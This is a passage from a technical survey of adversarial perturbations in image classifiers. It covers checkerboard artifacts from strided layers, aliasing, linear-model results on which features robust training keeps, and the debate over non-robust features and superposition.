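The kernel's positions do not overlap, so every pixel appears in exactly one output and meets exactly one weight. Now add up all the outputs and take the gradient of the total. A pixel's gradient is simply the weight it met, and the top left corner looks like this:

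$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern repeats every two pixels and would be the same for any image. With a stride of 1, all four weights would contribute to the gradient of every pixel away from the border, so each of those pixels would have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the pattern would disappear.

Real networks mostly use 3-by-3 kernels, whose positions overlap unevenly at stride 2. In every 2-by-2 block of pixels, one pixel is multiplied by four of the nine weights, two pixels by two each, and the last by only one. Unless the values of the weights offset this imbalance, some pixels will have a larger gradient than their neighbors for reasons unrelated to the picture.

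Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, point out that the gradient passes backward through a strided layer by a *transposed convolution*. Image generators use the same operation to enlarge pictures, where it is notorious for producing checkerboards. A known way to prevent them is to use a kernel that is the convolution of an all-ones block, as wide as the stride, with some other filter. In one dimension, convolving (1, 1) with ($a$, $b$) gives ($a$, $a+b$, $b$). At stride 2, half of the pixels receive the two outer weights and the other half receive the middle one, so the weights sum to $a+b$ in both cases.

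Training is unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, so Kinoshita and Kiya put a fixed smoothing layer before each stride. This removed the checkerboard from the gradient of the small network they examined. Smoothing also raised the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without data augmentation, for example from 81.2% to 86.2% for a ResNet-18.

A 1-by-1 kernel with stride 2 is the extreme case. It uses only one input position in four, so the other three quarters get no gradient through it. ResNets have such layers in their shortcut connections, but the main path alongside has wider kernels, so the skipped positions still influence the output.

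Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, showed the effect without any learned features. They used gradient descent to reconstruct a photograph from the internal activity of a ResNet34 with random weights, and the result was noisy. The reconstruction was much less noisy when they used a version of the network that shrinks its data by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring values. Neither network had been trained, so learning cannot explain the difference.

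Herdt and colleagues (2024) computed gradients at hidden layers of several ImageNet networks, including a robust ResNet50. They measured the gradients' roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring values. Then they averaged the gradient at each strided layer over four copies, three of them shifted by one pixel across, down or both. With the example kernel, this gives every pixel (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Roughness fell by 18.7% in the robust ResNet50 and by 13.2% in the standard one.

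Adversarial training had therefore not removed the checkerboard. The checkerboard accounted for a larger share of the roughness in the robust network, possibly because the rest of that network's gradient was smoother. However, these results are for hidden layers, and a checkerboard there need not reach the image. In a standard ResNet34 with a strong checkerboard in its hidden layers, the map at the pixels was smooth.

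The checkerboard in the gradient reflects a real dependence in the network, because the output depends more on a pixel that receives more weight than its neighbor. Herdt and colleagues found that smoother maps were worse at identifying the pixels whose removal lowers the network's score fastest, and they suggested that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because of its strides. An attacker can exploit that dependence, even though it has no visual meaning.

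### Max pooling, aliasing and patches

*Max pooling* shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, such as a 2-by-2 block. Only that value gets any gradient, and its position depends on the image. This produces scattered specks, whereas a stride would produce a regular grid. A small perturbation can also change which value is largest, which moves the gradient to another position.

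Shrinking an image can also cause *aliasing*, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one. If a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1, keeping every second value leaves +1, +1, +1, the same as a row of constant brightness would. In general, sampling makes frequencies above half the sampling rate indistinguishable from lower ones. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) notes that a network may therefore confuse small local perturbations with changes to the whole image. A texture too fine for people to notice can affect later layers in the same way as a broad change in brightness, and PGD will find such textures if they raise the loss.

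Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, do most of their shrinking at the start. A typical one cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each, which amounts to a 16-by-16 kernel with a stride of 16. By the arithmetic above, the gradient inside every patch is a mixture of the same fixed patterns, in proportions that vary from patch to patch. Nothing in this step makes the gradient match where patches meet, so one would expect seams every 16 pixels. The experiments in this section all used convolutional networks, so they don't establish how visible these seams are after adversarial training.

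### What adversarial training can change

Adversarial training can weaken the grid by changing a kernel's weights. On a patch of uniform brightness $b$, the example kernel outputs $2b$, and an L-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift that output by $4\epsilon$. A kernel with four weights of 1 outputs $4b$, but the same attack can still shift its output by only $4\epsilon$. Where the useful content of an image is smooth, adversarial training should therefore favor even weights, which leave no checkerboard. Grabinski's group had earlier measured less aliasing in the downsampling layers of robust classifiers than in those of non-robust ones, which fits this idea.

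But training cannot change the stride. A strided 1-by-1 kernel has no weights for the pixels it skips, so only other layers can compensate for the skipped pixels. The network also needs uneven kernels to detect edges and textures, and it would lose these details if it smoothed everything before each reduction in resolution. A faint grid can also remain if it adds little to the loss.

The most extensive evidence on weights comes from *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), which compared the 3-by-3 filters of 71 public robust classifiers, covering 13 architectures, with those of standard versions of the same architectures. Gavrikov and Keuper trained the standard versions themselves, except for ImageNet, where they used existing ones. The robust networks had fewer filters with near-zero weights, and their filters were more varied. A single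 basic shape accounted for 67% of the variation among filters in the standard networks, while the variation in the robust networks was spread more evenly across shapes.

Many filters in the last layer of a standard CIFAR-10 network resembled blurs, while their robust counterparts had richer structure. These results do not support the idea that adversarial training simply teaches a network to blur. Nearly all the robust networks had many first-layer filters that combine a pixel's colors and ignore its neighbors. Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters act as thresholds, like those in the digit network, and remove perturbations from parts of the image. But they do no smoothing, so sharp differences between neighboring pixels can pass through them in both directions.

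The study did not look at strided layers separately. The gap it measured between robust and standard filters also shrank on harder datasets, from 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison left out the first layer of the ImageNet networks because its kernels are larger than 3 by 3.

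### Experiments that change the layout

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) tested whether replacing strides makes a network less vulnerable. They compared strides, max pooling and average pooling on CIFAR-10. Average pooling replaces each window with its mean, so all four pixels in a 2-by-2 window get the same share of the gradient. The researchers proved that, in an untrained network, each average-pooling layer divides the gradient's size by the square root of the number of values averaged. Three layers of 2-by-2 averages would therefore make the gradient 8 times smaller.

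They trained 20 networks of each kind, apparently without adversarial training. All three kinds had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. The benefit was smaller than predicted because training had made their gradients about ten times larger. A network whose layout gives it small gradients at the start can therefore lose much of that advantage during training.

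Grabinski and colleagues changed the layout of networks that went through adversarial training by adding a method called FLC pooling. To shrink a layer's data, FLC pooling converts it into frequencies, discards those too high for the smaller size, and converts the rest back. This removes aliasing completely. They trained with one-step perturbations, which take little compute but can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, the same failure against PGD that the one-step network showed in 2017. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255. Blur pooling is an older method that reduces aliasing without removing it.

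| Network | Downsampling | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preact-ResNet-18 | Usual | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | Blur pooling | 86.2% | 78.4% | 1.3% |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 38.4% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Usual | 86.7% | 83.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Blur pooling | 91.4% | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | FLC pooling | 84.9% | 53.8% | 39.5% |

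The perturbations made for the usual network also consisted of fine, high-frequency patterns, while those made for the FLC network altered the broad structure of the image. The layout may not be the cause of this difference, because the usual network had lost its robustness, and non-robust classifiers tend to have noisy perturbations whatever their layout. A fair test would compare two networks that are about equally robust. CIFAR-100 would have suited this comparison better, since no network overfitted in this way there, and FLC pooling still raised accuracy under PGD from 15.4% to 19.8%.

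Other results in the paper suggest that aliasing accounts for only a small part of the networks' vulnerability to attack. With ordinary training, FLC pooling raised accuracy under a very weak PGD attack (1 brightness level) from 7.2% to 10.0%. In the paper's comparison of training methods, the smaller network reached 40.4% robust accuracy when trained with PGD perturbations and unchanged downsampling, compared with 38.4% for FLC pooling with one-step training. PGD training took more than three times as long.

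Removing aliasing can introduce a different artifact. FLC pooling cuts off high frequencies abruptly, and *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) shows that this leaves ripples around edges, such as repeated outlines near a zebra's head. The paper's new version tapers the frequencies before cutting them off. On standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, it raised accuracy under an adaptive form of PGD by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points in three architectures and lowered it by 0.8 in a fourth.

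The clearest evidence that a network's layout shapes a perturbation comes from standard *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel of a scene. In *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020) attacked two such networks on 2,975 street photographs and averaged the frequency spectra of the perturbations. For one network, ICNet, the result was a grid of sharp peaks, which corresponds to a regularly repeating pattern in the image. The grid hardly changed when they used a different kind of attack, a larger budget or more steps. The other network produced a box shape.

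ICNet resizes its data by interpolation at six points. When Kapoor and colleagues changed only the interpolation method, the grid changed, and smoother methods made it fainter. They also built a filter to suppress the frequencies found in perturbations from a single attack. It improved ICNet's score by an average of 8 percentage points over six attacks, five of which they hadn't used to build the filter. This suggests that different attacks leave similar patterns. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the grid could be much stronger or weaker in a robust classifier.

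### Telling the sources apart

These experiments suggest four checks for an artifact of unknown origin. The table gives the result one would expect in each case.

| Check | Grain from the attack | Pattern from the layout | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the norm | Changes character | Keeps its spacing | Stays on the same part of the object |
| Average over random restarts | Fades | Remains | Remains if the restarts agree |
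| Move the image by one pixel | Has no stable position | Stays fixed to the frame | Moves with the object |
| Swap the downsampling | Changes little | Changes or disappears | Mostly remains |

An L1 attack leaves only dots, but their positions can still reveal the network's layout. One test is to divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and count the dots at each of the four positions. If strides have no effect, each position should get about a quarter of the dots. A clear excess at one position would suggest a stride of 2.

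Averaging 100 restarts makes independent noise ten times weaker but doesn't weaken a grid that sits in the same place every time, so the grid may become easier to see. When Menn and colleagues summed perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of an image on a single standard network, a faint checkerboard appeared, and adding more noise made it more obvious. But because restarts can end far apart, averaging could erase real features along with the noise.

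The shift test compares the perturbations found by attacking the original image and a copy moved by one pixel, after the second perturbation is moved back. Averaging the realigned perturbations over the four combinations of zero or one pixel across and down cancels a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Strides in later layers can leave patterns with longer periods, and a full average for patches of 16 by 16 pixels would need 256 positions. The shift may also change the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues found that a standard network's predictions were consistent under shifts 86.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% with FLC pooling.

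Replacing the downsampling layers is the most direct check, but retraining the network afterward would also change its learned features. Herdt and colleagues avoided this by training only small replacement layers to imitate each strided layer after the first, leaving all other weights unchanged. Their robust ResNet50's accuracy on unaltered images was 57.86% after the replacement, compared with 57.89% before. Running the same attack on both versions and comparing the perturbations would show how much of the remaining pattern comes from those strides.

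## Why does robust training keep some features that people cannot see?

Some of the patterns in a robust classifier's perturbations are features the classifier learned because they lowered the training loss, rather than effects of the attack, strides or pooling. Such a pattern could look like a dog's ear or like nothing a person would recognize. For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly which features adversarial training should keep.

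### A worked example with a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of the sum. The *margin*, $y\sum_i w_i x_i$, is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every input by $\epsilon$ against its weight. This lowers the margin by

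$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

so each weight costs the classifier $\epsilon$ times its size, whether or not the feature is any use.

Now suppose that each feature equals $y\mu_i$ plus Gaussian noise. The number $\mu_i$ is the feature's *signal*, and here every signal is positive. The noise is independent from feature to feature and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere, and the two classes are equally common. With non-negative weights, the accuracy under attack is

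$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \epsilon)}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. The attack has the same effect as subtracting $\epsilon$ from every signal. If $\mu_i$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, any weight on that feature lowers the fraction, so its best weight is zero. The other weights should be proportional to $\mu_i - \epsilon$. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived this rule, known as *soft thresholding*, for the best linear classifier under L-infinity attacks.

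The table applies the rule to three features with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Only the ratios between the weights in a column matter.

| Signal | Signal after an L-infinity attack | Standard weight | Robust weight, L-infinity | Robust weight, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Weak features do the most harm when there are many of them. If a hundred such features replace the single feature of 0.05, and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the standard weights give 99.98% accuracy on unaltered inputs but 38% under the L-infinity attack, which is worse than guessing. The robust weights are zero for all hundred features and give 99.5% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 97.8% under the attack.

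The L2 column differs because an L2 attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. The accuracy under attack becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\mu_i}{\lVert w \rVert_2} - \epsilon\right)\right)$$

and the budget now subtracts the same amount whatever the weights are. The best weights therefore point in the same direction as they would without an attack, and the weak features stay. Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind does better in this setting, provided that $\epsilon$ is smaller than the L2 norm of the signals. If one class is more common than the other, the optimal cutoff between the classes moves, but the direction of the weights still doesn't change.

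An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 could reverse the weakest feature by using the whole budget on it. The attacker then couldn't change the strong feature, so the classifier loses little by keeping the weak one.

The training objective selects features by the strength of their signal relative to the budget. The formulas have no term for human vision, so visibility matters only as far as it correlates with that strength. Suppose that one corner of the frame is slightly brighter in photographs of one class, with a signal of 0.15. A person would probably never notice, but a classifier trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 should still use it. A cat's whiskers are easy to see, but they appear in a different place in every photograph, so their average signal at any one pixel may be below the threshold.

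A feature that robust training barely keeps, such as the 0.15 feature, can still be prominent in an L-infinity perturbation, because the attack uses only the sign of each weight, not its size.

### Where the linear model stops

The model treats the features as given, but a deep network computes its features from many pixels, and an attack of size $\epsilon$ can change such a feature by much more or much less than $\epsilon$. The model also assumes that training finds the true signals. With a limited training set, some chance patterns will seem strong enough to keep, so the amount of data and the size of the network also matter.

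The assumption of equal noise matters most for the L2 result. For example, suppose one feature has a signal of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and a fainter one has 0.05 for both. The two features predict the label equally well on their own. Standard weights are proportional to the signal divided by the noise variance, so the faint feature gets ten times the weight of the strong one. The resulting classifier is right on 92% of unaltered inputs but only 50% under an L2 attack of size 0.1.

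The best robust weights are proportional to $\mu_i/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Here $\tau$ is about 0.053, which cuts the faint feature to roughly half the weight of the strong one. Accuracy is then 85% without the attack and 80% with it. An L2 budget can greatly shrink a faint feature's influence, but in this model it never removes the feature. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, apart from overall scale, only one linear rule is optimal for Gaussian classes with a general noise covariance, as long as the budget is not too large.

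*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect in a model that fits a Gaussian to each class. With an L2 budget, robust training learned the correct class averages but overestimated the noise. The overestimate was proportionally largest in the directions with the least noise, so the model relied less on its faintest features.

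### Useful features that an attack can reverse

The paper by Ilyas and colleagues is better known for its experiments on photographs. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so under the worst allowed perturbation:

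$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. The feature of 0.05 in the table is therefore non-robust under both norms, even though the best L2 classifier uses it. The definition applies to each feature separately, while an attacker has to deal with all of them together. Ilyas and colleagues say adversarial training prevents a network from learning a non-robust *combination* of features, which is compatible with the linear result.

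To show that standard networks use non-robust features, researchers trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard training. They then used PGD to change each training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network classified it as a different class, and they changed the label to match. In one version of this dataset, the new class was random. In another, it was the next class on the list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and every label looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine animal classes, with a budget of 3.

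| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels are the stricter test because a network that had learned from the visible cats would call a cat in the test set a deer. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of test images and the correct label on 43.7%. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, so they contained patterns that predict the label in real photographs.

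The result reversed when the perturbations came from a robust classifier. A network trained on the shifted labels predicted the correct label on 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label on 65.5%. Ilyas and colleagues explain that perturbations this small rarely change a robust classifier's prediction, so they don't contain strongly predictive non-robust features. This is fairly direct evidence that adversarial training removes most of what the standard network used.

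With random labels, though, a network trained on images perturbed using the robust classifier still reached 25.2% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations therefore carried some information about the target class, but that information was not necessarily invisible to people. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still push it slightly toward the new label, and a network can learn from that push when the labels are otherwise random.

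Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the datasets made with a standard network, using only ten provably robust features. The classifier correctly labeled 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random labels and 6.8% after training on the shifted ones. He concluded that the random-label result should be interpreted cautiously and that the shifted-label result is better supported. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of the main reasons they had made the shifted-label dataset.

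Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing whatever a robust classifier ignores. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen photograph and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's last layer before the output had similar activations for both images. They gave the altered photograph the training image's label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

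| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training on images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training on images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy under attack stayed at 48.2% even with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second kind of attack. Changing only the training images therefore gave standard training a good part of the benefit of adversarial training.

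The altered images contain whatever the robust network responds to, which could include patterns that mean nothing to a person. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which extends the idea to medical scans, says that people generally can't recognize non-robust features, which look like noise when isolated. But a pattern that people can't recognize isn't necessarily non-robust, because it can still be strong enough to survive any allowed perturbation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training should keep such a pattern, but they didn't design any of their experiments to look for one.

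### Perturbations that contain no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also fool a network without using any feature of the data. His method pushes an image toward the target class for one network, while ten others with the same design hold it to the correct class. Each step follows

$$-\left(\nabla_x L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\right)$$

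where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. The second term cancels the changes that would also move the other networks toward the target, and what remains is specific to $f$.

Nakkiran tried these perturbations on a newly trained network and then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The L-infinity budget was 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the L2 budget was 2.5.

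| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on shifted labels: correct answers | After training on shifted labels: shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

In "Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled the attacked network nearly every time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the target class. He calls such weaknesses "bugs" because they are flaws in one trained network, not features of the data.

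He also built a dataset with no vulnerable direction. Its images are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9 on these images. But after a ResNet18 had trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of their labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but it lost that robustness while memorizing the wrong labels.

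Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two kinds of perturbation and uses "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

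Bugs raise the loss under attack without improving accuracy, so any that remain after adversarial training show that the training did not fully succeed. The artifacts they cause should differ between two robust networks trained from different random starts, and artifacts made for one should have little effect on the other. Nakkiran's photograph experiments did not test this prediction because they used only standard networks. One test would be to run his attack on one robust network while requiring that ten other robust networks still assign the image to its original class.

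### Fragments and contaminants

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a good one can produce a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust. Suppose $x_1$ always equals the label, and $x_2$ is faint noise, unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The combination $x_1 + 20x_2$ has a correlation of 0.98 with the label, all of it due to $x_1$. An L-infinity attack of 0.1 can shift the combination by 2.1, more than enough to reverse its sign, and 2.0 of that shift comes from $x_2$.

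Adversarial training should remove the useless part of a contaminated feature like this one. Because $x_2$ has zero signal, its best weight is zero under any budget, and only $x_1$ should remain. Goh did not test this by adversarial training. He wanted to know whether contamination could explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues, and he was surprised that their shifted-label experiment rules this out. Engstrom and colleagues explained that an attack on a contaminated feature would change only the useless part, so a new network would connect the visible part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

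Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are fragments of things people recognize. A network might detect a dog partly by the texture of its nose, which is too small and faint to withstand an attack and means little to a person on its own. They call such features *entangled* with robust ones and distinguish them from accidental patterns in a dataset that are unrelated to the object.

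They trained networks on perturbed images with random or shifted labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn mostly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on photographs altered to match a robust classifier's responses. These photographs should contain only robust features, so a network that had learned only accidental regularities should do no better than chance on them.

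| Test images | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, shifted labels | Nine ImageNet classes, random labels | Nine ImageNet classes, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Matched to a robust classifier, L2 budget 0.25 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Matched to a robust classifier, L2 budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

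The shifted-label results are stronger evidence, because leakage of robust features would push their accuracy below chance. Accuracy is about twice chance on ImageNet, which is good evidence for entanglement, but only two or three percentage points above chance on CIFAR-10.

These numbers have another possible explanation. The test assumes that a robust classifier responds only to robust features. If it also responds to some small, weak patterns, as the linear model with an L2 budget predicts, then the altered photographs also contain those patterns, and the networks may have recognized them directly. Either explanation would mean that robust classifiers and non-robust features are not cleanly separated.

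If entanglement is common, adversarial training should keep the fragments that are strong enough and drop the rest along with the accidental regularities. The remaining artifacts should then lie on the object, near the nose or the whiskers, even if they look like specks. Springer and colleagues did not examine where artifacts lie, but they found that a standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 79.9% of test images matched to a slightly robust network (L2 budget 1/16). The figure was 58.3% for images matched to another standard network and 56.3% for images matched to a network trained with a budget of 1. They suggested that a little adversarial training removes features that differ from network to network, while a lot of it also removes useful, fairly robust features. This fits the rise and fall in accuracy, but the experiment did not identify the features.

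### Mixtures inside the network

Two other explanations concern how a network stores its features. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that during standard training each hidden unit picks up small amounts of many unrelated patterns besides its main one. They call these additions "dense mixtures". Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.01 on each of a thousand others. An ordinary image contains few of the other patterns, so they hardly affect the unit's output. An attack that adds all thousand at strength 0.1 changes the output by 1, as much as the unit's own pattern would at full strength.

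On this account, adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps the main patterns, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call it purification. They proved that standard training can leave a ReLU network vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size, and that adversarial training with a simple one-step attack then makes it robust to every perturbation of that size. Their theorem covers robustness but not what the patterns look like, so a pure pattern could still be one that no person would recognize. Any leftover mixture would look like a jumble of unrelated patterns.

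A related idea is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. This is possible if only a few features are active at once. Each feature gets its own direction in the layer's space of activity, but these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. If forty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating all forty by 0.05 moves the target by 0.2. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that attacks exploit this interference. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack would activate many features that have nothing in common except that their directions overlap with the target's.

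Researchers tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training of the same networks reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In the networks they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

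For real photographs, Gorton and Lewis used public ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

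The evidence from the toy networks is stronger than the evidence from ResNet18, where the researchers could not change superposition to see whether robustness changed as a result. They acknowledge this and say that other causes may contribute. Adversarial training might also make a layer's activity easier to describe for some other reason, though they could not think of one.

Their account predicts that features with little interference will survive adversarial training. The toy networks support this, but they also kept some superposition, so an attack could still combine unrelated features. The resulting artifacts would persist even if every feature made sense to a person.

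*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop the features that an attack can reverse, because each reversed feature adds to the loss and because these features interfere more with the rest. The first reason depends on the task. A network that has to reconstruct every feature is penalized for each one an attack reverses, but a classifier is penalized only if its final answer changes. A classifier can therefore keep a few reversible features as long as the others outweigh them.

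### Pixel-like, high-frequency and non-robust

A pattern's frequency is how rapidly its brightness alternates across the image. Fine stripes have a high frequency, and a slow gradient from dark to light has a low one. A single bright pixel combines low and high frequencies, so a speck is not purely a high-frequency pattern. Even if high-frequency patterns are non-robust, it does not follow that adversarial training removes all grain and specks.

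Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured the frequencies in the gradients that PGD follows. They applied a cosine transform to the gradient of the highest class score and averaged the result over each dataset's validation images. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them toward lower ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the standard network's gradients were already strongest at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. The results were similar with another network design and with L2 attacks.

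Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time led to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks against the robust one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies without changing which ones were most vulnerable. A network trained on ImageNet can therefore have non-robust features that vary slowly across the image. Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations can be imperceptible on the larger datasets, so people may not notice a low-frequency pattern, let alone recognize it.

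The datasets differ in which frequencies carry useful information. When the researchers removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. In terms of the linear model, high-frequency patterns have more signal on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets, so a robust classifier benefits more from keeping some of them there.

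High frequencies can be informative but not robust, or neither. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained networks that classified images correctly from their high-frequency content alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this result as another example of learning from data that looks meaningless. Goh compared simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the high-frequency ones were both less useful and less robust to L2 attacks.

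Maiya and colleagues also varied how they split the training perturbation between the lower and upper halves of the frequency range. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more low-frequency perturbation generally made the networks more robust and less accurate on unaltered images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply at the most extreme setting. On CIFAR-10, as the perturbation shifted away from high frequencies, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply. A CIFAR-10 classifier thus needs training against fine patterns to become robust, even though robust training shifts its gradients to lower frequencies.

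## Does a perturbation's appearance show how robust a classifier is?

A perturbation that people can interpret is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because some classifiers that produce such perturbations are still easy to fool. Robust training does make perturbations easier to interpret. Most robust classifiers have what researchers call *perceptually aligned gradients*, which means that following the classifier's input gradients makes an image look to people more like the target class.

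### From robustness to appearance

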